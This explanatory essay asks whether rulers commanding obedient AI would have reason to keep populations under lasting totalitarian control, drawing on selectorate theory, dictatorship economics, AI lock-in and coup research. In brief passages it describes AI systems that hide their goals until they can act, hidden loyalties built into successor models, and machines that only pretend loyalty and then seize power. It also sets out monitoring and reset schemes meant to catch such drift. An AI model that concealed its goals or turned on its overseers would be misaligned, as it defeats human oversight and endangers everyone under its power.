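# Would rulers with advanced AI have reason to keep a population under lasting totalitarian control?

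## The question, and why past totalitarian regimes ended

Totalitarian rulers try to direct most of what people do, say and believe. An ordinary dictator forbids his subjects to organise against him but otherwise leaves them alone, while a totalitarian ruler also decides what they read, whom they must admire and often where they work. The standard examples are the Soviet Union under Stalin, Nazi Germany and China under Mao. None of these regimes kept up such control at full strength for more than a few decades. There is now a small body of writing on whether technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), could let a future ruler keep it up for centuries or longer.

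A ruler might be able to keep a population under lasting totalitarian control without having any reason to do so. Suppose a man commands an army of obedient AI, meaning AI that does what its controller intends, whatever the controller's aims are. He has no foreign enemies and does not age. He could make every citizen attend a rally each morning for a thousand years, but that does not mean he would gain anything by it. A twentieth-century dictator could at least claim that his informers guarded him against people able to overthrow him. A ruler is secure if he faces no serious threat from subjects, rivals, other states or the AI systems that serve the regime. A secure ruler cannot make the dictator's claim, so he would need some other reason for totalitarian control.

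A ruler has an instrumental motive for surveillance if he wants it because it serves another aim, such as staying in power. He has an intrinsic motive if he wants something for its own sake, as some people may want to dominate others. If his rule were perfectly secure, fear of revolt would no longer give him a reason for surveillance, but any desire to dominate people would remain.

"Rational" can be used in two senses here. In the sense usual in economics, people act rationally when their means fit their aims, whatever those aims are. A more demanding sense also requires the aims to be worth having. A ruler who builds an apparatus to extract daily praise from a billion people may be rational in the first sense but foolish or monstrous by the standard of the second. An intermediate test is whether the control is wasteful, meaning that it sets back the ruler's aims other than domination more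 than it advances them. A ruler who loves domination can practise wasteful control without any error of reasoning, because domination is itself one of his aims.

### What a ruler can do with a population

Totalitarian control is only one course among several. A ruler with overwhelming power over a population can:

- control it, through surveillance, indoctrination, punishment or the management of births;
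- share wealth with it;
- leave it alone;
- remove it, either by killing people or by letting their numbers fall over generations;
- replace it with made minds, which might be AI systems of new design or uploaded minds (hypothetical software copies of people's brains that think as the people do and can be copied, paused or edited).

A ruler can combine different ways of treating a population. He could make everyone rich and still read their letters. The Nazi government kept most Germans under control while it murdered German Jews. A future ruler might leave the living in peace but discourage births and replace the shrinking population with software. So a secure ruler's subjects might fare badly even if he had no use for control, and he might keep watching them even if he could easily be generous.

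### How earlier regimes ended

Later writers about AI have drawn on the account of past totalitarian regimes in the economist Bryan Caplan's *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Caplan starts from a list in George Orwell's *1984* of four ways a ruling group can fall: outsiders conquer it, it governs so badly that the masses revolt, a strong and discontented middle group forms beneath it, or it loses confidence in itself.

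Revolt from below played little part in the cases Caplan reviews. Military defeat ended Nazi rule after twelve years. Hitler had no serious opponents at home once he was dictator, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy than he did, so Caplan thinks a more cautious Hitler would have ruled for life. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Their power was very secure while their policies were starving millions, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. This counts against the common belief that the Soviet and Chinese systems changed course because they had become unworkable.

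In Caplan's account, the Soviet and Chinese regimes changed through succession. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to follow Stalin, kept the basic structure of the state but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. He also told the party that Stalin had been a tyrant, which demoralised it. Other leading Communists then removed him, which is the closest Caplan's account comes to an elite coup. They silenced discussion of the party's mistakes but did not bring back mass murder. By 1985 the party was running short of reliable veterans of the Stalin years and chose Mikhail Gorbachev. He lost control of his moderate reforms, and the Soviet Union was gone by 1991. China changed faster. Mao died in 1976, and after a brief struggle Deng Xiaoping took over. He in effect returned farming to private hands and let people resume fairly normal lives, though the government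 was still a dictatorship.

Caplan argues that the successors softened because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Senior officials, who travelled, knew this best. A regime can shut itself off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but then it learns nothing from abroad and in the long run falls behind neighbours who may one day remove it at little risk. Caplan concludes that the danger would be greatest under a single world government, or in a world divided among a few totalitarian states, because officials would then have no better life elsewhere to compare with their own. Better surveillance worries him less, since Stalin's successors kept a nation in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. He sees the main threat to such a regime as party officials who have privately stopped believing, so he fears brain scans that could expose them, drugs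 that make people docile, genetic selection, and medicine that keeps the first dictator alive.

The evidence for this account is thin, as Caplan admits. He has few regimes to study, and the collapses in the Soviet bloc were so closely connected that he counts them as one observation. North Korea also does not fit his account well. The Kim family has handed power from father to son twice while bordering a rich and free South Korea, and it has not relaxed its rule nearly as much as Khrushchev or Deng did.

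Still, if Caplan is right about the Soviet and Chinese cases, they bear directly on whether rulers would have reason to keep such control. Totalitarian rule there ended because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it, though they probably could have. By Caplan's count, over 100 million civilians died under such governments in the twentieth century, and he holds that only a small fraction of the brutality was necessary for keeping power. Most of it was meant to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants. Nobody wants to change that much, so the rulers needed threats, which they made credible by carrying them out on a huge scale. Over time, he adds, the leaders of such movements lose interest in remaking human nature and concentrate on staying in control.

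Caplan also put the probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years, and then last for a thousand years or more, at 5%. His estimate falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease in that time, and rises to 25% if the number falls to one. With cheap genetic screening for personality, it would be 3% if parents stay free to use the screening as they like, and 10% under extensive government regulation. He calls these estimates guesswork. They cover only regimes that rule the whole world and last for a millennium, so a permanent tyranny in one large country would not count. They also don't separate the chance that someone gets the opportunity to establish such a regime from the chance that he wants to. Caplan was not thinking mainly of AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested in a 2006 paper that a nation or bloc might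 use a breakthrough in a technology such as AI or nanotechnology to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan thought it highly implausible, given modern communications, that the discoverers could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough.

### How AI could remove the causes of collapse

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that none of the past causes of collapse need apply in future. They study lock-in, where an institution or set of aims becomes extremely hard to change for a very long time. They claim that lock-in would be feasible given artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They discuss only briefly how likely anyone is to attempt it. Their examples include a permanent guarantee of democratic decisions, so what is locked in need not be a tyranny.

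The institution must first preserve its founder's aims without loss. Writing preserves them poorly. The Bible, for example, does not record enough of its writers' views to show what they would have thought about a technology they never imagined. An uploaded mind, or an AI system that had questioned the founder at length about hard cases, could answer such questions indefinitely. Digital storage also decays, but comparing several copies can correct the errors. Suppose each copy of a file has, independently, a one in a hundred chance of holding a wrong value at some point. A majority vote among three copies is wrong about three times in ten thousand, and among five copies about once in a hundred thousand. The error rate shrinks exponentially as copies are added. Repetition also protects computation. A calculation of *w* steps needs on the order of *w* log *w* steps once it includes enough repetition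 to keep errors rare, which is feasible even when *w* is enormous. These estimates assume that errors are independent, but a meteor could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would also have to spread its copies around the world.

AI systems would also have to act on those aims faithfully, and Finnveden and colleagues are less sure about this step. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its designers intend, which researchers call the alignment problem. They argue that a dominant institution would face an easier version of it, because human-level systems would be enough and, with no competitors, the institution could spend years testing each design. A system that starts out faithful might still drift as it learns about a changing world. To counter this, the institution could regularly reset its systems to a tested state, have less exposed systems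 supervise the more experienced ones, and present new dilemmas to several fresh copies of the original, each briefed in a different order, to see whether they agree. If some line of thought kept corrupting its systems, the institution could forbid it, and in the extreme case halt philosophy and technology altogether. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that these measures would practically eliminate drift, but they concede that they cannot list and exclude every source of it.

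The last requirement is that nobody can disrupt the arrangement. Here they assume an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. It would have no foreign conqueror to fear, and it would not depend on an ageing leader or on guards who might change sides. To prevent revolt, it could in principle assign one loyal AI system to watch each person at all times. They base their cost estimate on renting computer hardware roughly as powerful as a human brain, which cost about $10 an hour in 2022. Constant surveillance at that rate would cost nearly $90,000 a year per person, several times what the average person on Earth produces, so the scheme depends on cheaper computing. The price of computation has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold in a decade. One such decade would reduce the annual cost to roughly $300 to $15,000 per person, and they also expect AGI to make the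 institution far richer.

They doubt that the institution would need so much surveillance. It would have to stop people from acquiring weapons that could threaten it and from leaving for parts of space beyond its reach. Suppressing ideas, the most characteristic totalitarian practice, would serve little or no purpose once the regime's essential supporters were machines that dissidents could not convert. They allow for exceptions, such as arguments that might unsettle the AI systems, or a technology the institution could not safely let others develop. Killing everyone and replacing them with loyal systems would also work, but they describe it as "wildly beyond the requirements for stability". If they are right, AI that made permanent rule feasible would also remove much of the need for totalitarian control as a means of keeping power.

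Their argument about ageing is open to doubt, because death may have mattered less in the past than Caplan supposes. They mention a then-unpublished analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which estimated that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. By that estimate, most dictators lose power before they die of natural causes. This is compatible with Caplan's claim, which concerns a few exceptionally secure tyrants, whereas Sandberg's average also includes short-lived military rulers. Sandberg's estimate does imply that a cure for ageing would do little for a ruler whose colleagues can still remove him.

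*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, examines how AI could end a ruler's dependence on his colleagues and everyone below them. Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. There were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. A man with an army of robots that obeyed only him would not need to persuade any soldiers before seizing power, and afterwards he would have none who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Strikes would lose their force if AI systems could do the strikers' work. He could even replace the allies who helped him take power with machines, so he would no longer have to bargain for support as earlier rulers did.

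Forethought describes several ways one person might come to command such a force. A head of state could insist, as commander-in-chief, that military AI obey him personally. The chief executive of an AI company could have its systems build a hidden loyalty to him into their successors, including those the army later buys. A small group with sole access to the best hacking tools could take over someone else's machines. All of these routes require AI far more capable than any that existed when Forethought wrote, and most require governments to hand over their armed forces to that AI. Forethought does not think the outcome is inevitable. Designers can train military systems to refuse unlawful orders and can divide command of them among many officers, so software could in principle refuse as conscripts once did. A would-be ruler also faces the risk that his machines are only pretending to be loyal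 and may seize power for themselves after his coup.

### Why the whole path may be unlikely

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address large global problems, gives a low estimate of the risk in *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (2024). It divides the path into three stages: a totalitarian regime has to emerge, dominate at least a substantial part of the world, and entrench itself indefinitely.

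Emergence is the easiest stage to imagine, because autocracy is common and, by recent measures, growing. Fortune (2026) reports that the V-Dem Project, which measures democracy worldwide, counts 92 autocracies and finds that 41% of the world's people live in countries that are becoming more authoritarian. But few of those governments attempt totalitarian control.

Global dominance is much harder. The British Empire at its peak ruled about a quarter of the world's land and people, and communist governments ruled about a third of the world's people in the mid-1980s, but no totalitarian state has come close to ruling everyone. An aspiring permanent dictator would face resistance from his own citizens and every other country, and some new technologies would help his opponents, for instance by making it easier to share information. If he won, he would still have to foresee centuries of social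 and technical change that might end his rule. 80,000 Hours expects people to fight hard against the attempt because its success would be so terrible, and says its low estimate depends partly on that resistance.

80,000 Hours gives a 25% chance that technology makes entrenchment possible over roughly the next century, a 25% chance that some leader or group then tries it, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. Multiplied together, these come to about 0.3%, though the organisation stresses that it is very unsure of each number. This is far lower than Caplan's 5%, but the two estimates are hard to compare. Caplan allowed ten times as long for the regime to appear and counted only governments of the entire world, whereas 80,000 Hours also counts permanent totalitarian rule over a single large country.

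For a ruler who is already secure, the technology exists and the attempt at dominance has succeeded, so the first and last factors no longer lower the estimate. The remaining factor is the 25% chance that anyone would want to entrench his rule. 80,000 Hours supports this factor mainly with examples of rulers who tried to live longer, among them Chinese emperors who drank elixirs of immortality and Kim Il-Sung, who had transfusions of young people's blood. These examples show that some rulers want to last, but not what they would do with their subjects if they succeeded. A ruler can entrench himself forever and still let everyone else live much as they please.

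## The view that control is a rational means of keeping power

Arguably, even a well-entrenched ruler would be unwise to leave his subjects alone. Any billion people will include some who would remove him if they could, and he cannot know which of them might find a way. They are less likely to succeed if he watches everyone, keeps them unarmed and stops them from organising. He need not enjoy doing this, since he does it to keep power.

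Economists and political scientists have modeled this kind of reasoning formally, mostly by assuming that a ruler wants to stay in office at the lowest cost. None of the models discussed here includes AI, so their implications for it have to be inferred. But they include quantities that obedient AI would change, such as the number of supporters a ruler needs and the cost of calling out his troops.

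### The price of supporters

Selectorate theory starts from the fact that no ruler has ever governed alone. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes every political system by two numbers. The selectorate, *S*, is the number of people with some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, *W*, is the smallest number of them whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a mass democracy, the selectorate is the electorate. In a one-party state, the selectorate may be the party's members, and the winning coalition may be a few dozen generals and officials.

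Leaders spend their revenue on public goods, such as the rule of law, which benefit everyone, and on private goods, such as bribes and monopolies, which go only to the coalition. They keep what is left. Suppose a leader has $1,000, and spending it all on a public good would be worth $20 to each person in the country. If she needs ten supporters, she can give each of them $100 instead, and they will prefer the money. If she needs a hundred, she can give each only $10, and they will prefer the public good. So leaders who depend on many people have reason to govern well, whatever their character.

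The size of the selectorate matters because a supporter takes a risk by changing sides. A challenger can promise him anything today, but once in office the challenger will keep the people he gets on with best, and the defector has only a *W*/*S* chance of being one of them. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, derive a condition for supporters to stay loyal, which can be written as

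*v*(*g*) + *u*(*z*) + [*δ*/(1 − *δ*)] × (1 − *W*/*S*) × *u*(*z*) ≥ *v*(*g*′) + *u*(*z*′).

Here *g* and *z* are the public and private goods that the leader provides in each period, and *g*′ and *z*′ are the best that the challenger can offer immediately. The functions *v* and *u* measure how much people value them, and *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight people give to the next period relative to the present one. The third term on the left is the future income a defector should expect to lose, and it can be very large. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith assume that the value of private goods grows with their square root. If *δ* is 0.9 and both sides offer the same public goods, a leader who needs 10 supporters from a selectorate of 1,000 can keep each of them by giving about a hundredth of the private goods that the challenger is offering. If she needs 500 of the 1,000, she must give each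 about a thirtieth.

Leaders therefore do best with a small coalition drawn from a large selectorate, and some have cut their coalitions by force. Saddam Hussein became president of Iraq on 16 July 1979. Six days later he told a meeting of the government's leading figures that he had discovered a plot, which he probably invented. He named 68 of those present, and armed guards took away the men who would not leave. Those he had not named cheered him, and his regime later executed 22 of the 68. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith point out that such a purge has to be a surprise, because supporters who saw it coming would usually change sides first. Each of them stands to lose far more by being purged than he would gain by surviving.

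A ruler with obedient AI would not need the surprise. Once machines had replaced his allies, as Forethought expects they could, *W* would include only him, and he would not have to give private goods to anyone. He would also have no supporters left, and in the model leaders provide public goods for their supporters' sake.

Some evidence suggests that rulers do not automatically relax control as their position becomes safer. In Growth Lab's *#DevTalks* (2022), a seminar at Harvard, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith reported that the longer a leader has been in office, the fewer coups and revolutions he faces. His supporters have learned that he trusts them, so he can pay them less. But in their regressions, long-serving leaders also allowed less freedom of assembly, restricted the press more and used more torture, while leaders with larger coalitions did the opposite. Bueno de Mesquita called the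 tests quick and dirty, and every leader in the data still had rivals, so they are weak evidence about a fully secure ruler. He added that rulers often liberalise when others believe they are dying, because nobody trusts them to go on paying, but a ruler who did not age would not reach that stage.

### The threat of revolt

A ruler who needs no supporters may still face a revolt. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's 2008 model, the population can rebel. Some public goods, such as free speech, a free press and freedom of assembly, help people work productively but also help them organise, so they raise the probability that a revolt succeeds, *r*(*g*). A ruler who faces a serious threat can either expand public goods until people no longer want to rebel or cut them until people no longer can.

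In their numerical example, a revolt threatens leaders whose coalitions have between 39 and 662 members. Below that range, people are discontented but cannot organise, and above it they can organise but are fairly content. Within the range, leaders with coalitions of up to 494 members do better by cutting public goods, and the rest do better by expanding them.

The choice also depends on where the government's money comes from. Its revenue is *R* + *Nρφ*(*g*), where *R* is income that needs little work from citizens, such as oil revenue or foreign aid, and the rest is tax. Tax revenue depends on the number of residents *N*, the tax rate *ρ* and the output of each resident *φ*(*g*), which rises when people are free and well informed. A ruler who relies on taxes therefore loses revenue by closing newspapers, while one who relies on oil loses very little. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested this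 on governments under pressure from revolt. Those with plenty of oil or aid tended to cut public goods and become more authoritarian, while those without such income tended to expand public goods and democratise.

An economy run by AI would resemble an enormous oil field, because its owner could ban every meeting in the country without losing revenue. This is probably the best support in the formal literature for the view that AI would make control rational. However, some oil-rich countries, such as Norway and Canada, are democracies. *Economic theories of dictatorship* (Debs, 2010) reviews an explanation by the political scientist Thad Dunning. Oil makes office more valuable, which favours dictatorship, but it also reduces the pressure to tax private fortunes, so the rich have less to fear from democracy. Dunning finds that the first effect matters more as oil makes up a larger share of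 national income. If the ruler's machines produced nearly everything, their share of national income would be close to 100%.

The prediction applies only while revolt is a real possibility. Otherwise, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect this kind of income to make no difference to how much freedom people have. A loyal robot army would bring *r*(*g*) close to zero however freely people met, and nobody gains by joining a revolt that cannot succeed. Automating the economy would therefore make repression cheaper, but a ruler with an automated army would have less need for it. By this reasoning, a ruler would have most reason to repress people if he had automated the economy but could not yet rely on an automated army.

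The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson model politics as a conflict between a rich elite and a poor majority. As Debs explains their model, the poor can threaten revolution only occasionally, because it is hard to get so many people to act together. The elite can offer them money when the threat is high, but the poor know that the payments may stop once the threat has passed. The elite can make a credible promise by democratising, because a transfer of political power is harder to reverse. When inequality is low, modest payments are enough to prevent a revolution. At moderate levels they are not, and the elite would lose more by repressing the poor than by sharing power, so the country democratises. When inequality is high, the elite would lose more by sharing power, so it represses the poor.

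The evidence for this pattern is mixed. Debs reports that the political scientist Christian Houle, using what he considers a better measure of inequality, found little support for it. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith object that the model leaves out the possibility of buying off some of the poor, and that its revolutionaries do not make strategic choices.

If the model is roughly right, an elite with machines that could put down any uprising would have no need to give up money or power, because the poor could never again make a credible threat. It would also have no need to repress anyone, since repression in the model exists to prevent revolution. But while the machines were being built, people who could see what was coming would have reason to act while they still could, and the elite would have reason to restrain them until the machines were ready. AI might also offer a way to avoid this conflict,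 since a system that could lock in a dictatorship could also guarantee a promise to share wealth. An elite that expected to win, however, would have little reason of its own to bind itself to such a promise.

### Loyalty, repression and ignorance

*The Tinpot and the Totalitarian*, by the economist Ronald Wintrobe (1990), describes two extreme types of dictator. The tinpot wants palaces and Swiss bank accounts, and spends as little as he can on staying in office. The totalitarian wants as much power over the population as he can get. Wintrobe (1998) gives Anastasio Somoza of Nicaragua and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines as examples of tinpots. According to The Independent Review (1999), a dictator in Wintrobe's general model maximises a weighted average of power and personal consumption, with these two types at the ends of the scale.

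Tinpot and totalitarian rulers both get their power from a mixture of loyalty and repression. Loyalty takes time to build, through jobs, favours and good government, but a ruler can change the level of repression quickly. When the economy grows, loyalty grows with it. The tinpot needs only enough power to remain in office, so he can repress people less. The totalitarian takes the chance to repress them more, because he wants the additional power. In *How to understand, and deal with dictatorship*, Wintrobe (2001) adds two more types. Timocrats, who care about their people's welfare, also ease repression in good times, while tyrants, who have little loyalty to rely on, increase it.

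AI could bring far more growth than any of these rulers ever saw, which would widen the difference between the types. A tinpot with an obedient army would have enough power without his subjects' loyalty, and he would repress them only as far as his safety required. A totalitarian would use the same technology to extend his control, but Wintrobe defines him as valuing power over people beyond what he needs to stay in office, so his motive is intrinsic. Wintrobe's theory therefore supports the instrumental view only for the minimum repression that a ruler's safety requires.

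More repression also leaves a ruler knowing less about who wants to remove him, because frightened people do not say what they think. Wintrobe called this drawback the dictator's dilemma. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) begins with Nicolae Ceauşescu, the Communist ruler of Romania. In late 1989 he stepped onto a balcony in Bucharest expecting the applause he had received there before, but the crowd jeered, and within four days he and his wife were dead.

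In their model, neither the ruler nor the opposition knows whether the ruler is popular, but both see a public signal, such as the mood of a crowd. A popular ruler always appears to have support, but an unpopular one may appear to have it too, because people pretend, and they pretend more often when the regime is more repressive. The more often they pretend, the less the ruler can learn from visible support. Suppose he has a 30% chance of being popular. If people under an unpopular ruler pretend to support him 10% of the time, visible support raises that chance to 81%. If they pretend 90% of the time, it raises the chance only to 32%.

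A ruler in the second position can call out his security forces, which is expensive and may be unnecessary, or do nothing and risk Ceauşescu's mistake. A very repressive ruler already pays these forces and they cost little to use, so he calls them out every time. A mildly repressive ruler can usually trust that public shows of support are sincere. Rulers between these extremes have to gamble if they were unlikely to be popular to begin with. A managed election can help, because winning persuades opponents that the ruler may really have support, even though he sometimes wins by fraud.

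AI could ease the dilemma in two ways. A ruler could use it to monitor private conversations, which might reveal what people really thought even if they were too frightened to say it in public. If machines did his fighting, he could also keep his forces deployed permanently at almost no cost. But he would then gain much less from the monitoring, because a ruler whose forces are always ready and can always win can stay in power without knowing whether people love or hate him.

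### Who guards the ruler

The remaining danger comes from the ruler's own forces. If he keeps the army weak, a mob or a foreign state may remove him, but any army strong enough to protect him is also strong enough to depose him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. Gehlbach and colleagues also mention that the greater the threat to a regime, the more it must pay the people who carry out its repression, so a ruler's threats may become too expensive to carry out and people may stop believing them.

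The same fear affects how dictators run their economies. Many long-serving dictators have presided over miserable economies, even though the economist Mancur Olson compared a settled ruler to a "stationary bandit", who taxes moderately and invests because he expects to collect for years. Debs notes that when a dictator falls, a member of his own government usually takes his place, which makes a successful minister dangerous. A dictator may therefore give his officials short and uncertain postings so that none of them can build a following, as rulers did in Mughal India, the Ottoman Empire and Mobutu's Zaire.

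A dictator may gain by wasting his country's wealth. In Debs's model, citizens want to back a competent rebel. When the country is well run, only a competent insider gains by taking over, so challenging the dictator proves the insider's ability. But if the dictator squanders the country's wealth, every insider wants to replace him, and citizens can't tell whether a challenger is competent or merely discontented. Debs finds that dictators have good reason to promote growth if they are militarily very weak or very strong, and the least reason if they are in between.

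AI would end the guardianship dilemma if it really were obedient. A ruler would not have to pay machines that had no ambitions of their own, or set up rivals to balance them, and he could appoint the best available system to every post without fearing it. He would be one of Debs's very strong dictators, so some of the misrule of past dictatorships would no longer serve a purpose.

In practice, a ruler would have trouble knowing whether the machines are obedient. Forethought notes that researchers have already trained AI systems that hide their goals until they get a chance to act on them. Inspectors may miss a hidden loyalty if their own AI is weaker than the system they are examining, or if they cannot see its training data. The people who build and maintain the machines could then threaten the ruler, as palace guards once did. He would have good reason to watch a few thousand engineers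 very closely, but little reason to watch a billion farmers and shopkeepers unless any of them might also get the tools to break into his systems.

### What control would cost

A ruler with only a weak reason to police everyone may still do it if it is cheap. Suppose keeping everyone comfortable costs 10% of a country's yearly output and policing everyone costs 2%. If either would prevent a revolt, a selfish ruler will choose policing and save 8% of output.

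Now suppose AI multiplies output by a hundred while both costs stay the same. Output is then 100,000, of which comfort takes 0.1% and policing 0.02%, so the ruler can pay for both and keep 99,880. Choosing one over the other saves him so little that a slight preference could decide what he does. He may make everyone comfortable out of a little goodwill, or have everyone watched out of a little fear. He may well do both, so that people live in comfort under constant surveillance.

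With the same figures, even a slight fear of losing power can make policing worthwhile after the growth. If losing power would cost the ruler a year's output, spending 20 on policing is worthwhile at first only if it raises his chance of keeping power by at least two percentage points. After the growth, the same spending is worthwhile if it raises that chance by at least 0.02 percentage points.

These results depend on costs staying fixed. If the population also grew a hundredfold, or if people's idea of comfort rose with output, the share spent on comfort would not fall in this way. The example also counts only money, leaving out anything else a ruler might lose by policing people, such as their candour or their inventions.

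### A thousand years in power

Most rulers of the past could ignore very small dangers because they expected to rule for a few decades at most. A ruler who does not age would have to take them more seriously, because the risk accumulates over the years. If he has a 1% chance of being overthrown each year, his chance of lasting a thousand years is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. To have an even chance of lasting that long, he must keep the yearly risk to about 0.07%.

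| Yearly risk of overthrow | Chance of lasting 20 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 37% |
| 0.07% | 99% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 90% |

Cutting the yearly risk of losing power from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise a ruler's chances of lasting twenty years by less than two percentage points, and he might reasonably decide not to bother. The same cut would raise his chances of lasting a thousand years by more than fifty points. A ruler who hoped to last that long would gain from removing dangers his predecessors would never have noticed, and if AI has also made policing cheap, he has little reason not to pay for it.

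How much a ruler would gain from removing a small risk of losing power depends on how much he cares about the distant future. If he values each year of rule 3% less than the year before, eliminating a 0.1% yearly risk would make his whole future worth only about 3% more to him. For a ruler who cares about the year 3000 as much as about next year, the same change would be worth an enormous amount.

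The value of controlling a population also depends on how much of the danger to the ruler comes from it. If a ruler's AI systems had a 0.1% chance each year of turning on him, and his subjects had a 0.001% chance each year of overthrowing him, his chance of lasting a thousand years would be 36.4%. Making his subjects completely harmless would raise it to 36.8%, whereas halving the risk from the AI systems would raise it to 60%. A careful ruler would work on the AI systems first. He would also have to ask whether the policing created new dangers, since a rival could seize a system built to watch everyone, and whether surveillance deters revolt in practice, which is a question for studies of existing autocracies.

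### Weapons that a few people could make

These arguments all rest on the ruler's fear of losing power, so they weaken as he becomes more secure. But he may also have reason to watch people who have no interest in taking power. Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most drawn so far have been useful or at least survivable. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. One example would be a biological technique so powerful and easy to use that one malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions.

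Deterrence might not stop such a person, and punishing him afterwards would be pointless. The authorities would have to catch him while he prepared the attack, and since he could be anybody, they would have to be able to watch everybody. Bostrom argues that worldwide surveillance and effective global government would protect against a wide range of such inventions. He treats this as one reason in their favour, which is stronger the more likely it is that black balls exist. He also discusses the dangers of such a system, including tyranny.

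If millions of people had AI systems able to design new weapons or build more capable AI, defenders would have to be ready for every kind of attack those systems might invent. Inspecting known laboratories and data centres would help for a time, but equipment would become easier to hide as it got smaller and cheaper. Preventing the first disaster might then require monitoring almost everyone. Whoever ran the monitoring would hold enormous power, so giving everybody powerful AI might lead to the concentration of power it was meant to avoid.

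This reason for control would remain even if everyone were prosperous. Prosperity may leave fewer people wanting to overthrow the government, but one person is enough to set off a weapon of this kind. If one person in a hundred million would do so, a population of eight billion includes eighty such people. The reason applies to selfish rulers, who would worry about their own lives and property, to kind rulers, who would also want to protect their subjects, and even to democracies.

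There are several objections to this conclusion. Vaccines, protective equipment or changes to the human immune system might make an engineered virus survivable, in which case it would not be a black ball. A ruler with the best AI would be well placed to develop these defences, though a vaccine would not help until people had received it. He could also allow only AI that refuses to design weapons, and keep track of the few machines able to make them. That would be much less intrusive than watching every home, and it might be enough as long as such machines remained large and rare. Universal surveillance might also be needed only until better defences were in place. Finally, a government that can see everything might make these weapons itself, which is a strong objection from its subjects' point of view but would not trouble a ruler who trusts himself.

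### What the argument leaves out

If the instrumental argument works, it gives a ruler reason to know what people are making, to keep dangerous equipment away from them and perhaps to stop them from raising an army, but not to make them miserable. Earlier rulers could sometimes gain from keeping people poor, because hungry and isolated people find it hard to organise. A ruler whose machines watch everyone does not need to keep people poor, since a well-fed person under observation cannot assemble a weapon either. In the invented example, keeping people comfortable takes a thousandth of his output. He could keep that thousandth by making them miserable, but more people would then have a reason to hate him.

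The argument also does not require the ruler to control what people believe, since dissidents could not turn his machines against him by persuasion. A surveillance system could be designed to report only signs of weapon-making, leaving religion, gossip and contempt for the ruler private. He would still have reason to censor instructions for making a plague.

One version of the argument extends to controlling what people want. A ruler might think it safer to remove the desire for violence, with drugs or lifelong indoctrination, than to intercept every violent plan. But he could not rely on the treatment to work on everyone, so he would still have to watch people to find the exceptions. If the surveillance is good enough to find them, the treatment adds very little safety, though a ruler planning very far ahead might still want it. A ruler who builds a surveillance system only to look for weapons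 will also have most of what he needs to enforce belief, and could do so with little extra effort if he ever wanted to.

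## The view that a secure ruler would have no reason to oppress

A ruler whose machines do all the work and all the fighting gains almost nothing by making his subjects miserable. Some writers on AI conclude that he would probably treat them well. They reason roughly like this:

1. Rulers have mostly oppressed people to take their labour and wealth or to stay in office.
2. Obedient AI would give a secure ruler wealth and safety without any oppression.
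3. Generosity would then cost him almost nothing.
4. Most people, including most rulers, wish others slightly more good than ill.
5. So most secure rulers would treat people well.

Seth Herd (2026) defends the whole argument in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*. ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human at almost everything. The essay grew out of a debate with cousin_it, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. They privately exchanged draft statements, and each revised his own in response to the other's. They went through about ten rounds in a month and published the results in August 2026, still disagreeing.

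In their debate, Herd is more afraid of giving powerful AI to many people, some of whom might use it to build terrible weapons, while cousin_it is more afraid of leaving control of it to a few. Both would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, or that it acted on human morality instead of one person's orders. Herd defends rule by one person only as possibly the least bad of the outcomes he thinks likely.

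### Oppression as a means

A leader's apparent evil may come largely from the demands of his office. In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Oliver Habryka (2026) takes this idea from *The Dictator's Handbook*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's popular account of selectorate theory. A leader who depends on a small winning coalition has to buy off cronies, crush rivals and suppress everyone else, whatever he would prefer to do. Habryka is fairly sure that Putin does not love authoritarian rule for its own sake, and doubts that he enjoys faking elections or disposing of disloyal generals. Putin probably does love being admired, but that does not require his admirers to suffer.

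Habryka infers all this from the demands of the office and offers no evidence from Putin's life. Selectorate theory can explain a leader's purges, but it cannot show whether he hated or enjoyed them, because either kind of leader would carry out the same purges if he needed them to stay in power.

Herd adds greed and ignorance to the list of causes. He attributes the atrocities in Leopold II's Congo and the hardships of Russian serfdom mainly to the pursuit of wealth. He also estimates that under dictatorships, famines caused by bad management killed at least ten times as many people as malice did, though he notes that the ratio depends on how one counts deaths that rulers did not want but were willing to accept. In one of his examples, a Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals to meet the target that he crippled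 production for years. A ruler with honest and highly capable AI would have known the promise was absurd.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with Caplan's view that Stalin and Mao used most of their brutality to turn ordinary people into willing servants. A ruler with the same ambition would still have a reason to be brutal after his machines had made him rich and safe.

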